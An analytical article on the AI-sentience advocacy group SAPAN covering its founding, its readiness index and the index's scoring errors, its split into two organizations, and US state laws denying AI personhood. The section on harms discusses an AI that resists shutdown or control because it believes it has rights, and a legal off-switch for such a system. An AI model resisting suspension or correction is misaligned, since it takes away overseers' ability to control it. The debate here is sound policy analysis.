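# SAPAN (Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network): founding, leadership and organizational history

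## Why Tony Rost founded SAPAN

Tony Rost, a technology executive, founded the Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network (SAPAN) around the start of 2024 to prepare law and policy for the possibility that some AI systems become sentient. SAPAN was a small nonprofit in Portland, Oregon, and has since split in two. The educational half kept the original legal entity and is now called The Harder Problem Project. The advocacy half is The Harder Problem Action Fund. According to the Action Fund's post *A governance window for AI welfare in the EU AI Act*, the Action Fund tracks legislation and lobbies, while the Project explains consciousness science to journalists, clinicians and researchers.

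Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or suffering. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026), which scores 31 jurisdictions on their preparedness, takes this definition from the philosopher Jonathan Birch and distinguishes sentience from consciousness, which covers subjective experience of any kind. AI welfare means both the interests an AI system would have if it were sentient and the work of taking them into account. SAPAN was a 501(c)(3) charity, and the Project still is one. This is a tax-exempt US organization whose donors can deduct their gifts and whose lobbying is limited by federal law.

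### The founding account and its dates

Nearly everything on record about SAPAN's origin comes from its founder, Tony Rost. In a late-2025 comment on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, Rost recalled watching AI accelerate and assuming that "the usual machinery was spinning up somewhere", by which he meant lawyers drafting frameworks, advocates mapping the policy landscape and working groups taking on the harder questions. He went looking and found almost nothing. This bothered him less than the prevailing view that such work was premature. By his account, that view went beyond skepticism about current systems to a strategy of delaying governance. He does not name anyone who held it.

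The literature of the time partly supports Rost's account. By the end of 2023, Jeff Sebo and Robert Long had argued that people should acknowledge a duty of moral consideration toward AI systems by 2030, and a team led by Patrick Butlin had checked existing AI architectures against six scientific theories of consciousness. Rost cites both works in his 2026 paper, but he describes a shortage of people turning such arguments into statutes and procedures. In 2026 he compared six established indices of AI readiness, from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and Stanford University, and reported that still none addressed whether AI systems might themselves deserve moral consideration.

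Rost made the same distinction when another forum user remarked that SAPAN sounded much like Eleos AI and asked whether the two had been in touch. Eleos is a research group in Berkeley, California, whose mission is listed on Charity Navigator's *ELEOS AI RESEARCH INC* page as "Investigating AI sentience and wellbeing." Rost called the two organizations complementary, saying that Eleos did original research on AI welfare while SAPAN worked on policy and legal infrastructure.

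Rost has given two founding dates. On the EA Forum, he wrote that he started SAPAN in "late 2023", but in a 2026 funding request on Manifund, a site where charitable projects seek donors, he put the founding in January 2024. Both could be right if he began work in 2023 and registered the organization in 2024, though he does not say so. The closest thing to an outside record is an entry in a nonprofit database, Cause IQ's *Sentient Ai Protection and Advocacy Network (SAPAN)*, which lists the same federal tax number as the funding request and gives 2024 as the year formed. That favors January 2024 as the date of the legal entity, though the entry gives no month. Oregon's incorporation filing would settle the date, but neither of Rost's accounts includes a copy.

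His earlier career is easier to check in one part than in the other. He describes two decades as a technology executive, and on Manifund he reports a current post at a technology services firm, which he does not name, leading more than 150 people in six countries. His public service has left a paper trail. Leslie Porter (2025), in *Legislative Review of Executive Appointments*, a memorandum for an Oregon Senate committee, attaches a roster of the State Workforce and Talent Development Board. It lists Anthony "Tony" Rost as a governor's appointee for a term from May 25, 2018 to May 24, 2021. Appointments to the board require Senate confirmation, which matches his account. (The roster also places another appointee in the same numbered seat for overlapping terms, so it is good evidence that the governor appointed him and weaker evidence of how long he sat.)

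The board has between 30 and 35 members, most of them from business. It helps the governor write the state's workforce plan and serves as the main advisory committee to the Employment Department. So Rost's statement on the forum that he served a term "advising" the state describes the position better than the funding request, which calls it a "role in Oregon state government." None of this is experience in consciousness science or AI law, but it helps explain why he was surprised not to find a similar body already meeting.

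### The argument for preparing early

Rost starts his argument with history, writing that societies have a dismal record of recognizing who can suffer, including infants, animals and entire human populations. The Manifund request cites slavery, factory farming, and the period when medicine did not acknowledge that infants feel pain. In each case, he argues, people underestimated who could suffer.

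Every item on the list is there because later generations came to see it as a failure to notice suffering, so the list cannot show how common the opposite mistake is, seeing suffering where there is none. Unlike infants and animals, a chatbot learns from human writing, so it can talk fluently about feelings whether or not it has any. Rost's own sources suggest that people may already be overestimating AI sentience. He cites a nationally representative survey in which one in five US adults believed that some AI systems are sentient now, as well as the Butlin team's finding that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness. The history does show that confident denials of suffering have been wrong before and have greatly harmed those whose suffering was denied.

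Rost writes that waiting for certainty has in practice meant "wait until the harm is undeniable and the victims are beyond help." He draws on two ideas to support this argument in his 2026 paper. The first is Birch's concept of a sentience candidate, an entity for which there is credible scientific evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience. Birch holds that this is enough to warrant protective governance, without proof. The second is a dilemma described by the technology scholar David Collingridge. Governments can still shape a technology while it is new, but they know too little about what to do. By the time they know enough, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. The Action Fund's post on the EU AI Act gives an example. The Act must be reviewed by August 2029 and every four years after that, while scientists may need decades to agree about machine consciousness. In the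 meantime, a definition drafted without considering machine consciousness could close the question.

However, part of Collingridge's dilemma is that people who write rules early know little about what they are regulating. The dilemma therefore supports building the ability to judge claims of sentience, for example through an expert committee or trained professionals, much more than it supports fixing particular protections for AI systems in advance. Rost's paper mostly measures this ability. SAPAN did some work on both, ranking 30 governments in its Artificial Welfare Index and drafting model legislation.

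The last step in Rost's argument is a comparison of costs. "The cost of building capacity that proves unnecessary is low", he writes, while the cost of needing capacity that nobody built could be high. He estimates neither. Low cost is easy to believe for a guide that helps journalists report on the subject, but it would need evidence for a statute that restricted what developers may do with their systems. In the paper's section on limitations, Rost also mentions that preparing for AI sentience "could normalize premature sentience attributions", but he leaves this out of the comparison.

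The argument does not require that any existing system feels anything. "We don't claim current systems are sentient," Rost wrote on the forum, and the Manifund request includes no claim either way. By contrast, the United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR, 2025) presents itself as the joint creation of Michael Samadi and "an AI named Maya". Crouse (2025), in *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks*, reported that UFAIR's leadership consisted of three humans and nine AI bots.

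### Whether the work is premature

In his 2026 paper, Rost first answers an objection he also met at the outset: why measure readiness for something that may never happen? He repeats his point about timing, then cites forecasts. In one survey, 67 specialists gave a median probability of 20% that digital minds would be created by 2030. In another, of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, the median estimates for AI with subjective experience by 2034 ranged from 25% to 30%. Rost calls such odds comparable to those that justify spending on pandemic preparedness and climate adaptation, though he gives no figures for the comparison. His definitions also make subjective experience a broader category than the capacity to suffer, so an AI that can suffer cannot be more likely than one that experiences anything at all, and may be much less likely.

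Some philosophers think the work may be late. Rost cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, who argue that today's language agents may already meet the conditions for consciousness if global workspace theory is correct. The theory ties consciousness to an architecture in which specialized processes share information through a common workspace. Rost treats their view as a minority position, and the Butlin team reached more cautious conclusions from the same theory.

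He also replies that the preparation would be useful anyway. Flexible institutions and good research help with any new technology, and professionals who have practised reasoning about unfamiliar minds can use what they learned in other work. This argument is convincing for the general capacities but weaker for those that deal only with sentience, which Rost calls "more narrowly targeted" and which SAPAN existed to promote.

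Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at the AI company Anthropic, gave a different reason for haste in an August 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Fish argued that there is so much still to learn about assessing AI welfare reliably that the work has to start now. A skeptic could accept this and still hold that research should come first and law later, which is close to the view Rost says he encountered when he began. Rost's best answer is probably the narrow one in the Action Fund's post, that legislatures are writing AI law now, whether or not the research is done, and some of those laws will be hard to revisit.

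### Whether it does harm

A more serious challenge comes from people who think it is dangerous to treat AI welfare as a live issue. The most prominent is Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, whose *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) states flatly that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He argues that controlling a system more capable than all of humanity would be hard enough, and that controlling one that believes it may be conscious and has rights of its own "may well be impossible". He criticizes Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on a document saying that the company is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally. Suleyman expects a system trained this way to act as though it were entitled to freedoms and protections. He repeated the argument on the Forward Future podcast, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's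 feelings* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reported him saying that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures and that he would oppose them for as long as he held his post.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, a working paper from November, object more specifically to legal personhood for AI, which they call "both unjustified and disastrous". Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. They argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. Even if today's leading systems were conscious, they argue, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness to ground personhood, increasingly so as those systems come to work more like swarms than individuals.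 They do not rule out artificial consciousness, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, considers it inappropriate to rule out personhood merely because a system runs on silicon.

Both objections address the wider idea rather than SAPAN, and they do not apply to it equally. The danger Suleyman describes in 2026 arises in training, and Rost's organizations do not train models. A worry Suleyman expressed in 2025 is more relevant. Crouse reported that he feared people would believe in the illusion of conscious AI strongly enough to campaign for AI rights, model welfare and even AI citizenship. A group that asks governments to plan for sentient AI could strengthen that belief without endorsing it. Hoel and Aguirre's case applies to Rost's only if readiness leads to personhood, which his argument does not require. Surprisingly, Suleyman agrees with Rost on timing.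 He also wants public debate and shared norms now, because he thinks they cannot be added after the fact.

Alexander and Simon (2026) answer the safety worry directly in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, naming Suleyman among the prominent voices they are responding to. They examine how US law would treat a future AI that had a right to continued existence, and conclude that ordinary principles of rights-balancing and due process would still permit a mandatory off-switch in almost every scenario that matters for safety. The switch would suspend the system reversibly and store its weights and state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Suleyman's fear, though, is about how the system would behave, and a legal power to suspend it is of little use if it has learned to resist. Fish comes closer to addressing this in the Rodriguez interview, where he denies that welfare and safety are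 fundamentally in tension and says that many measures look good for both, though he works for the company Suleyman is criticizing.

Rost concedes in his paper that preparation might normalize premature claims of sentience, but he does not discuss it further. The Manifund request addresses the concern only indirectly. It cites research on misinformation which found that giving people an accurate framework in advance works far better than correcting a bad one later, and it describes briefing reporters on what AI sentience is and is not. By that reasoning, early education should make false attributions of sentience rarer, and it might, particularly where the material states plainly that the leading assessments find no strong candidate among current systems. The request cites reporters' interest in the briefings, but no measurement of what their readers went on to believe.

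## What SAPAN produced, from government rankings to guides for journalists

In his late 2025 forum comment, Rost wrote that SAPAN's first project was the Artificial Welfare Index, which compared 30 governments on recognition, governance and legal frameworks. He did not define those headings or give the scores or the method behind them. He also mentioned that SAPAN had recently published its "latest Sentience Readiness Report", which implies at least one earlier edition, but he did not describe the report's contents.

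The Sentience Readiness Index seems to have replaced the Artificial Welfare Index. When Rost listed on Manifund what the organization had built since 2024, he put the new index first and left the old one out. It is less clear how much of the earlier work went into the new index. It covers a similar number of jurisdictions, 31 in all (30 countries and the European Union), but it assesses universities, professions and public debate as well as governments. In his March 2026 paper, Rost calls it the first composite index of its kind, which would be odd if he considered the Artificial Welfare Index a first edition. Judging by its title and date, the Sentience Readiness Report may have been an early form of the new index.

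### How the Sentience Readiness Index works

Rost divides readiness into six categories. Policy environment covers laws and regulations that leave room for claims about an AI system's moral status. Institutional engagement covers the public bodies, funded programs and civil society groups that deal with AI sentience. Research environment covers academic work on consciousness. Professional readiness means guidelines and training for people in health care, law, the media and technology. Public discourse is the quality of press coverage and debate. Adaptive capacity is institutions' general ability to handle new problems.

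A rubric divides each category into parts that total 100 points. Policy environment has four parts worth 25 points each: legal definitional flexibility, policy framework existence, regulatory openness and foreclosure status. Research environment has two parts worth 50 points each, one for the freedom to do research and one for the capacity to do it.

Language models produced the first round of scores. Rost gave them the rubric, background on each jurisdiction and instructions, and ran them several times. Reviewers then checked the scores and the models' stated reasons against the available evidence, with input from the organization's science advisory board and outside consultants. They corrected errors and repeated the process until the results stabilized.

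The overall score is a weighted average. Policy environment and professional readiness count for 20% each because Rost thinks action is most directly needed there. The other four categories count for 15% each. The table shows the average score in each category and the calculation for the United Kingdom.

| Category | Weight | Average of 31 | UK score | UK score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy environment | 20% | 38.2 | 55 | 11.00 |
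| Institutional engagement | 15% | 20.4 | 35 | 5.25 |
| Research environment | 15% | 50.2 | 70 | 10.50 |
| Professional readiness | 20% | 16.5 | 20 | 4.00 |
| Public discourse | 15% | 24.1 | 40 | 6.00 |
| Adaptive capacity | 15% | 49.9 | 75 | 11.25 |
| Total | 100% | | | 48.00 |

Rost sorts the overall scores into five tiers: Unprepared (0–19), Minimally Prepared (20–39), Partially Prepared (40–59), Moderately Prepared (60–79) and Well Prepared (80–100). The United Kingdom came first with a reported 49.00, followed by the European Union at 46.75 and the United States at 45.25. These three and five others were Partially Prepared, the highest tier any jurisdiction reached. Another 21 were Minimally Prepared, and Russia (16.30) and Turkey (14.25) were Unprepared. The mean score was 33. Democracies averaged 36.1, compared with 22.4 for the seven jurisdictions with hybrid or authoritarian governments.

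On average, research is the strongest category and professional readiness the weakest. Rost writes that this is "universally" so, but in his own table research is the top category in only 12 of the 31 jurisdictions and professional readiness the bottom one in 20. Germany, for instance, scores 30 for professional readiness and 22 for institutional engagement. Research scores higher than professional readiness in every jurisdiction, by between 15 points in Russia and 52 in Japan and Canada.

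### What the scores measure

A government can score highly without having considered sentient AI. Mexico has the highest policy score, 62, which Rost attributes to several AI governance bills since 2020 and a proposed constitutional amendment giving its Congress authority over AI. This explanation does not mention sentience. China scores well on institutional engagement because it requires AI ethics committees. Rost concedes that these committees do not now deal with sentience, though they could be redirected to it. The European Union gets 55 for policy, although Rost notes that its AI Act has no provisions on the moral status of AI. Judging by their names, three of the four parts of the policy score give a jurisdiction points for leaving the question of AI sentience open, even if it has never raised the question.

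Rost accepts that the index, like every composite index, rests on value judgments. He replies that he states his weights openly and commits himself only to the view that societies should be able to respond appropriately to credible claims of sentience. The policy score goes somewhat beyond that. Someone who agrees with Hoel and Aguirre that legal personhood for AI would be a disaster could see a firm prohibition as good preparation, but the rubric appears to penalize it.

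Rost also argues that the index provides information that general AI rankings do not. His main example is the Netherlands, which ranks 7th on the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of government AI readiness but 19th on his. He attributes the lower rank partly to a policy score of 15. Austria scores 45 for policy under the same EU AI Act, so national law would have to explain the 30-point difference. The Netherlands' score also varied more between rounds of scoring than any other jurisdiction's, which makes it a poor example.

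### Errors and noise in the scores

The UK calculation gives 48.0, a full point below the reported 49.00. Rost warns of such gaps, "typically less than 2 points", and attributes them to rounding, since he calculated the overall scores from unrounded figures but published the category scores as whole numbers. But rounding cannot explain a full point, because it changes each category score by at most 0.5 and the weights add up to 1, so the weighted average can also change by at most 0.5.

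The same check fails for 15 of the 31 jurisdictions. Sweden has the largest gap, with a reported score of 36.25 but a score of 33.0 when calculated from its category scores. Using the published category scores throughout would move Sweden from 13th to 17th and put Japan ahead of the United States. It would also lower France's score from 40.45 to 39.95, just below the threshold for "Partially Prepared", though rounding could explain that difference.

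The errors may have arisen because the table combines figures from different rounds of scoring. Italy's scores hint at this, since Rost's text gives the country 5 for professional readiness and 55 for research, while his table gives it 10 and 40. Most of the errors are small, and the United Kingdom stays first either way.

The variation between rounds matters more. Fifteen jurisdictions went through at least three rounds, and their scores had an average standard deviation of 4.39 points. For the Netherlands it was 10.99, with scores from 30.4 to 50.3. With every other published score held fixed, the Netherlands could have finished anywhere from 1st to 19th. Scores for the United Arab Emirates ranged from 28.5 to 48.2, and its published score of 28.50 is at the bottom of that range. Rost writes that the United Kingdom and the United States stayed in the same tier throughout, but his own figures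 put the United States' lowest score, 38.5, in the tier below.

Rost tested whether the ranking depends on his choice of weights. He compared each alternative ranking with the original using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two lists are in the same order. With equal weights, the correlation was 0.995 and one jurisdiction changed tier. When he gave research and adaptive capacity 30% each and the other categories 10% each, the correlation was still 0.957, though ten jurisdictions changed tier. This is good evidence that he didn't choose the weights to produce a particular ranking, but it doesn't show that the underlying scores are right. Jurisdictions that do well in one category also tend to do well in the others, so almost any set of weights would give a similar order, even if the language models had just favored countries with a good general reputation.

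Rost's test of a different averaging method has a similar limit. An ordinary weighted average lets a strong category make up for a weak one, which Rost concedes may overstate readiness. A geometric average, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, penalizes uneven results. It produced nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.982, but rank correlation doesn't measure how far the scores fall. Applied to the published category scores, the geometric average lowers the UK's result from 48.0 to about 43.5 and Italy's from 23.9 to about 16.4, which would make Italy Unprepared.

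Rost acknowledges that the method's most basic weakness is the lack of independent raters scoring the jurisdictions blind, so he cannot say how closely qualified people would agree with the language models or with one another. He cites research in which strong language models agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, and another study in which ChatGPT labeled text more accurately than paid crowd-workers. In both studies the models judged text they were given, but rating a country's institutions also requires current facts about that country. Rost says language models may lack some of these facts, especially for recent events and less-covered regions. He calls the method a scalable first step and plans blind scoring for the next edition, followed by a full expert panel.

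He advises readers to rely on the tiers and treat the order within them as indicative. That works for jurisdictions well away from a boundary, but several are close to one. Australia, Canada and France are just above 40 and Austria is just below, all within 2.25 points of one another, or about half the typical variation between rounds. The index can support a broad contrast between countries near the top and those near the bottom. It also supports the headline finding that no jurisdiction reaches 60, since the highest score in any of the ranges Rost reports is 50.4. But that finding still depends on how strict the rubric is, and another panel might have drawn it up differently.

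### Guides for journalists and teachers

SAPAN works mainly in the professional category, which scored lowest in its index. Rost attributes the low scores to the professions having had no incentive to use consciousness research, although the field has had journals and university centers for decades. He describes therapists whose patients grieve when a company alters or shuts down an AI companion, and teachers whose students attribute feelings to classroom software. Both, he says, have little guidance. These needs are plausible, but Rost has a stake in the finding, as he discloses in the paper.

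Its main publication for professionals is the 2025 Media Guide, a 20-page document for journalists with advice on language, case studies and editorial frameworks. The file name already uses the Harder Problem name and ends in what looks like a date, December 13, 2025. SAPAN also offers teachers discussion guides at four levels, from elementary school to university. The website has a public data feed for the index and resource pages for people working in health care, journalism, education and research. All of it is free. Rost gives no figures for downloads or classroom use, so it is unknown how many people the material reaches.

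In the funding request, Rost argues that journalists need help now, partly because public interest in AI consciousness in 2025 exceeded its 2022 peak, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot was sentient. Much of the recent attention concerns users' mental health. Rost cites a San Francisco psychiatrist who reported hospitalizing 12 patients for psychosis linked to AI, and OpenAI's disclosure that 560,000 users a week show signs of a mental health emergency. These cases involve harm to people and would need careful reporting even if no AI system could ever feel anything, but they give SAPAN a practical subject on which reporters may want advice.

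According to Manifund, reporters at The Guardian, Semafor and Politico approached SAPAN while covering AI welfare and AI-related psychosis. Rost says that SAPAN explained common misconceptions to them and suggested how to avoid sensationalism. Two stayed in touch. One called the materials "fascinating" and still asks for updates, and the other regularly asks for introductions to experts. Rost does not name the reporters or cite any resulting articles. Published articles often don't mention background briefings, so this is no reason to doubt that they took place, but their effect on coverage is unknown.

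Rost says he also presented the index's method and findings at the Sentient Futures Summit in February 2026, a month before the paper. The three-day conference in San Francisco was about the effects of AI on animals and on potentially sentient machines, and its organizer, Sentient Futures, had expected 200 to 300 people. The audience was probably more receptive to the subject than most.

### Rost's article on state laws

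Rost reached readers outside that circle in June 2026, when he published *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) under his own name in The Regulatory Review, an online publication about regulation based at the University of Pennsylvania. The article covers US state legislation. The index doesn't reflect differences between states because Rost scores each country as a whole. By his count, at least nine state legislatures have passed or considered laws declaring that AI cannot be conscious, be a legal person or have moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted theirs. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, after the index's cut-off date.

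Rost objects that none of these laws expires, provides for scientific review or distinguishes today's AI from later kinds. He does not argue that they are wrong about current systems. He also doubts that most of the legislatures considered the question on its merits. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri share a list of 11 things that cannot be legal persons, including AI, weather and atmospheric gases, with definitions copied from Utah's law. The sponsor of Washington's bill introduced it three months after voters in the city of Everett gave a river legal rights.

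He proposes two changes that would leave the prohibitions in force for now. One is a sunset clause, under which a law lapses after, say, ten years unless legislators renew it. The other would require a legislative review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. Both would accommodate what he takes to be the legislators' main concern, that companies might escape liability by blaming their software. His claim that the laws close the question "permanently" goes too far, since a legislature can repeal a statute, but a sunset clause would force a vote that legislators could otherwise put off indefinitely.

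Rost cites the Dickey Amendment of 1996 as an example of how a law can discourage work it does not forbid. The amendment barred the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using funds to promote gun control. Although it did not ban research on gun violence, Rost says funding for that research fell by 96%. He acknowledges that the state bills do not restrict research funding and that any effect would have to work differently, so the example shows little more than that such a chilling effect is possible.

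Rost is also more cautious about the forecasts in The Regulatory Review article than in his paper, where he likened the odds to those behind pandemic planning. In the article, he points out that the survey of AI researchers leaves a 70% to 75% chance of no inner experience within a decade, and writes that such numbers do not "demand precautionary governance". The two statements are compatible, because a probability can justify some preparation without requiring it. But the second gives much weaker support for the work, and Rost bases the article's argument instead on the need for laws that legislators can correct.

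## How SAPAN split into a charity and an advocacy group

In the last quarter of 2025, SAPAN was still doing its education and policy work under one name. In his forum comment from that period, Rost described the work as benchmarking governments, drafting model legislation (bills that lawmakers can copy or adapt) and building coordination in a field that barely existed. Much less is known about these drafts than about SAPAN's rankings. Rost doesn't say which legislatures the drafts were for, what they would have required or whether any lawmaker used one. On Manifund, he leaves them out of his list of SAPAN's activities, perhaps because he was raising money there only for its educational work.

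The closest Rost has come to publishing legislative proposals is the pair of amendments to state bans in his June 2026 article in The Regulatory Review. He wrote it after the split, so it may not reflect what SAPAN had drafted. He also praises the United Kingdom for creating a standing committee on animal sentience "rather than legislating which species qualify," but the UK did both. Its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs, and lets ministers add other invertebrates. A similar law for AI would need a rule for which systems the committee should consider, and Rost doesn't propose one.

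Many specialists would probably have advised SAPAN against drafting bills. *Digital minds governance*, a report on interviews with experts, found that almost all of them opposed legislative action on digital minds for now. A few had mixed views, and one supported some legislation. The opponents' objection would be stronger against a bill that gave AI systems protections than against one that set up an advisory committee, and Rost's comment doesn't show which kind SAPAN was writing.

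### The split and its date

Rost writes on Manifund that the organization divided its education and advocacy work between two bodies with "separate strategy, finances, and operations." The Project kept SAPAN's legal entity, and the Action Fund, which also calls itself The Harder Problem Fund, took over the advocacy. The new name recalls the philosopher Ned Block's phrase "the harder problem of consciousness," his term for the difficulty of knowing whether a being built very differently from us is conscious. That meaning would suit the organization, though Rost doesn't explain the name in his Manifund request.

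Rost doesn't date the split either, so it has to be inferred. He was still writing as SAPAN's executive director in the last quarter of 2025. The file name of The Harder Problem media guide suggests December 13, 2025, but someone could have renamed an older file. The first firm date for the new name is March 4, 2026, when Rost signed his paper on the Sentience Readiness Index with The Harder Problem Project as his affiliation. The name probably changed in the last weeks of 2025, and had certainly changed by early March.

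The Action Fund may have started somewhat after the name change. Its undated post about the EU AI Act puts the Act's August 2029 review about three years away, which suggests the Fund was active by 2026.

The two organizations have separate websites and email addresses, but the public may find them hard to tell apart. The Regulatory Review identifies Rost only as executive director of "The Harder Problem", beneath an article urging legislators to change their bills.

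### How much a US charity may lobby

US tax law gives many nonprofits a reason to split into two organizations. A 501(c)(3) charity may lobby, but lobbying can't be a substantial part of its activities, and the statute doesn't define "substantial". A charity that wants a clearer limit can choose the expenditure test, under which the Internal Revenue Service measures lobbying by spending. The charity may then spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes. At most a quarter of that allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. A charity spending $50,000 a year could spend up to $10,000 on lobbying, including no more than $2,500 on appeals to the public.

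Charities that want to lobby more than section 501(c)(3) of the tax code allows often set up a sister organization under section 501(c)(4). The sister organization can lobby for its cause without those limits, but donors generally can't deduct their gifts. The Action Fund may be a 501(c)(4). Neither its post nor the Manifund request gives its tax status, but Rost calls the Project "the 501(c)(3) educational entity", which suggests that the Fund has a different status.

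Rost doesn't say that the lobbying limit led to the split, and it may not have been a pressing problem. The expenditure test counts money, so unpaid work doesn't use up the allowance, and by his account SAPAN ran on donated labor. If SAPAN had chosen the test, volunteers could have drafted bills and met legislators at almost no cost to its allowance. (Without that choice, the vaguer rule would have applied, and volunteers' time could have counted.)

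There may be other reasons for the split. Charities cannot support or oppose candidates for office at all, and a scorecard rating legislators can come close to doing so if it appears near an election. The Project can also brief reporters more credibly as a neutral source if another organization does the lobbying.

### State laws against AI personhood

The Action Fund has advertised for volunteers to follow AI bills across the United States for an hour or two a week and to write analyses, legislator scorecards and action alerts without inflammatory language. A small charity can spend only a little on alerts that ask the general public to contact legislators about a bill.

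The bills closest to the Fund's subject are those that deny AI legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties under the law. Legal personhood doesn't depend on being conscious; corporations have it, which is how they can own property and face lawsuits. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a LessWrong post summarizing a report on these bills, counts twelve states that have considered them since 2022 and four that have enacted them: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Rost's June article listed Tennessee's bill as pending, but the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy shows that it had become law by April 28. The law excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code.

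All four laws rule out legal personhood, according to Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola's *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026). The statements about consciousness that they quote come from bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin, which had not become law when they wrote in September. Ohio's House Bill 469 would make AI systems "nonsentient entities for all legal purposes," according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which analyzes bills for the state's lawmakers.

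Rost's article treats the two kinds of provision together, but his complaint that legislators are declaring certainty where the science is unsettled is strong against the Ohio bill and much weaker against a law like Tennessee's. Tennessee's law defines who counts as a person in the state's code, and it could be sound policy even if some machine were conscious.

The sponsors have had different reasons. Idaho's bill, sponsored by then-Representative Tammy Nichols, also covered animals, inanimate objects and the environment, and Alexander and Caviola write that the public discussion was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. North Dakota Representative Cole Christensen told Bloomberg Law, in *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*, that groups such as the World Economic Forum were trying to phase out Congress and the state legislatures. Utah's sponsor reportedly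 wanted to stop personhood from being "weaponized". The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) presented that state's bill partly as a response to robots appointed as chief executives and to deaths linked to AI companions.

Religion and liability come up most often in the newer bills. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, argues that only humans are made in the image of God. He also said in Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) that courts should hold the human wrongdoer responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind." Representative Cody Maynard of Oklahoma said similarly in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that companies must not be able to shift responsibility for accidents onto their AI.

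The law professor Michael Froomkin told SAN that making a program a legal person would cause such problems, because its makers might argue that they weren't responsible for what it did. But he thought it more urgent to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, since different liability rules apply to each. The *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* post adds that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm. It also questions whether denying AI personhood would stop a child from becoming attached to a chatbot.

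### The Action Fund's position and its effect

Rost's article is the best evidence of how the Action Fund views these bills. In its call for volunteers, the Fund mentions preventing "harmful AI legislation" but doesn't name a bill, and its post on the EU doesn't mention any state law. Rost would leave the bans in place for now but make them expire or come up for review.

Alexander and Caviola share his worry about closing the question too early, but they prefer narrower laws. In AI Frontiers, they suggest that a legislature worried about marriages between humans and AI could ban only those, and one worried about political power could ban AI voting. They give arguments for and against legal personhood more broadly. If an advanced AI agent could own property, courts could fine it or cut off its computing power, which might give it a reason to obey the law. But an agent with property rights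 could accumulate wealth at people's expense, and a company could make huge numbers of copies of an AI with the right to vote. They conclude that today's language models probably shouldn't have legal personhood.

Alexander and Caviola think the existing laws mainly stop judges from recognizing AI personhood in a court case. Their narrow ban would leave judges free to do so, while Rost's ban would take away that freedom until it expired. Rost's version is probably easier to accept for a sponsor concerned about liability, as Maynard is. Claggett has less reason to accept it, since he believes AI will "forever and always be non-sentient."

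There is no documented case of SAPAN or the Action Fund changing, delaying or defeating a bill. The Ohio bill had three committee hearings in October and November 2025, and the witness lists on the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page include nobody from either organization. The only witness listed as an opponent came from TechNet, a technology industry group. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI's dangers, testified in favor. The hearings took place around the time SAPAN was changing its name, possibly before the Fund existed, and the lists don't record letters or private meetings.

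*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports "virtually no organized opposition" to the bills in any state, Ohio included, and little input from experts on AI or consciousness. The court challenge to Utah's law came from the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, which argues that the law violates the separation of powers. The Regulatory Review reported in June 2026 that the case was still pending. An advocacy group that testified at hearings might be nearly the only organized opponent, but it would face large majorities like the one in Tennessee's House, which passed its bill by 93 votes to 2.

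### The Sentient 112 campaign

The Harder Problem Action Fund's European campaign is called Sentient 112, after Article 112 of the EU AI Act, which requires the European Commission to review the law. The campaign targets the general review, which the Act as adopted in 2024 requires by August 2029. But Article 112 also sets earlier deadlines that the Fund's post doesn't mention. Each year the Commission must consider whether to change the list of banned AI practices. By August 2028 it must also report on whether to amend the transparency rules, which include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. The 2028 review could suit the campaign well, since what chatbots must disclose is closely related to what users believe about them.

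The Fund overstates its access when it writes that Article 112 "creates formal input channels for outside organizations." The article requires the Commission to take account of the European Parliament, the Council, the board of national representatives that oversees the Act, and "other relevant bodies or sources." An advocacy group would come under the last phrase, which doesn't entitle it to a hearing or a reply. The Commission could easily overlook a small US nonprofit writing alone, so the Fund's plan to build a coalition for joint submissions makes sense.

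The post lists four ways to influence EU policy before the review. One is the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Fund hopes to reach the panel's members before they settle their priorities, but concedes that consciousness may fall outside the panel's remit on "systemic risk". The Act defines such risks by their effects on the EU market, such as harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That definition probably makes it much easier for the panel to take up people's attachment to chatbots than harm to the AI systems themselves.

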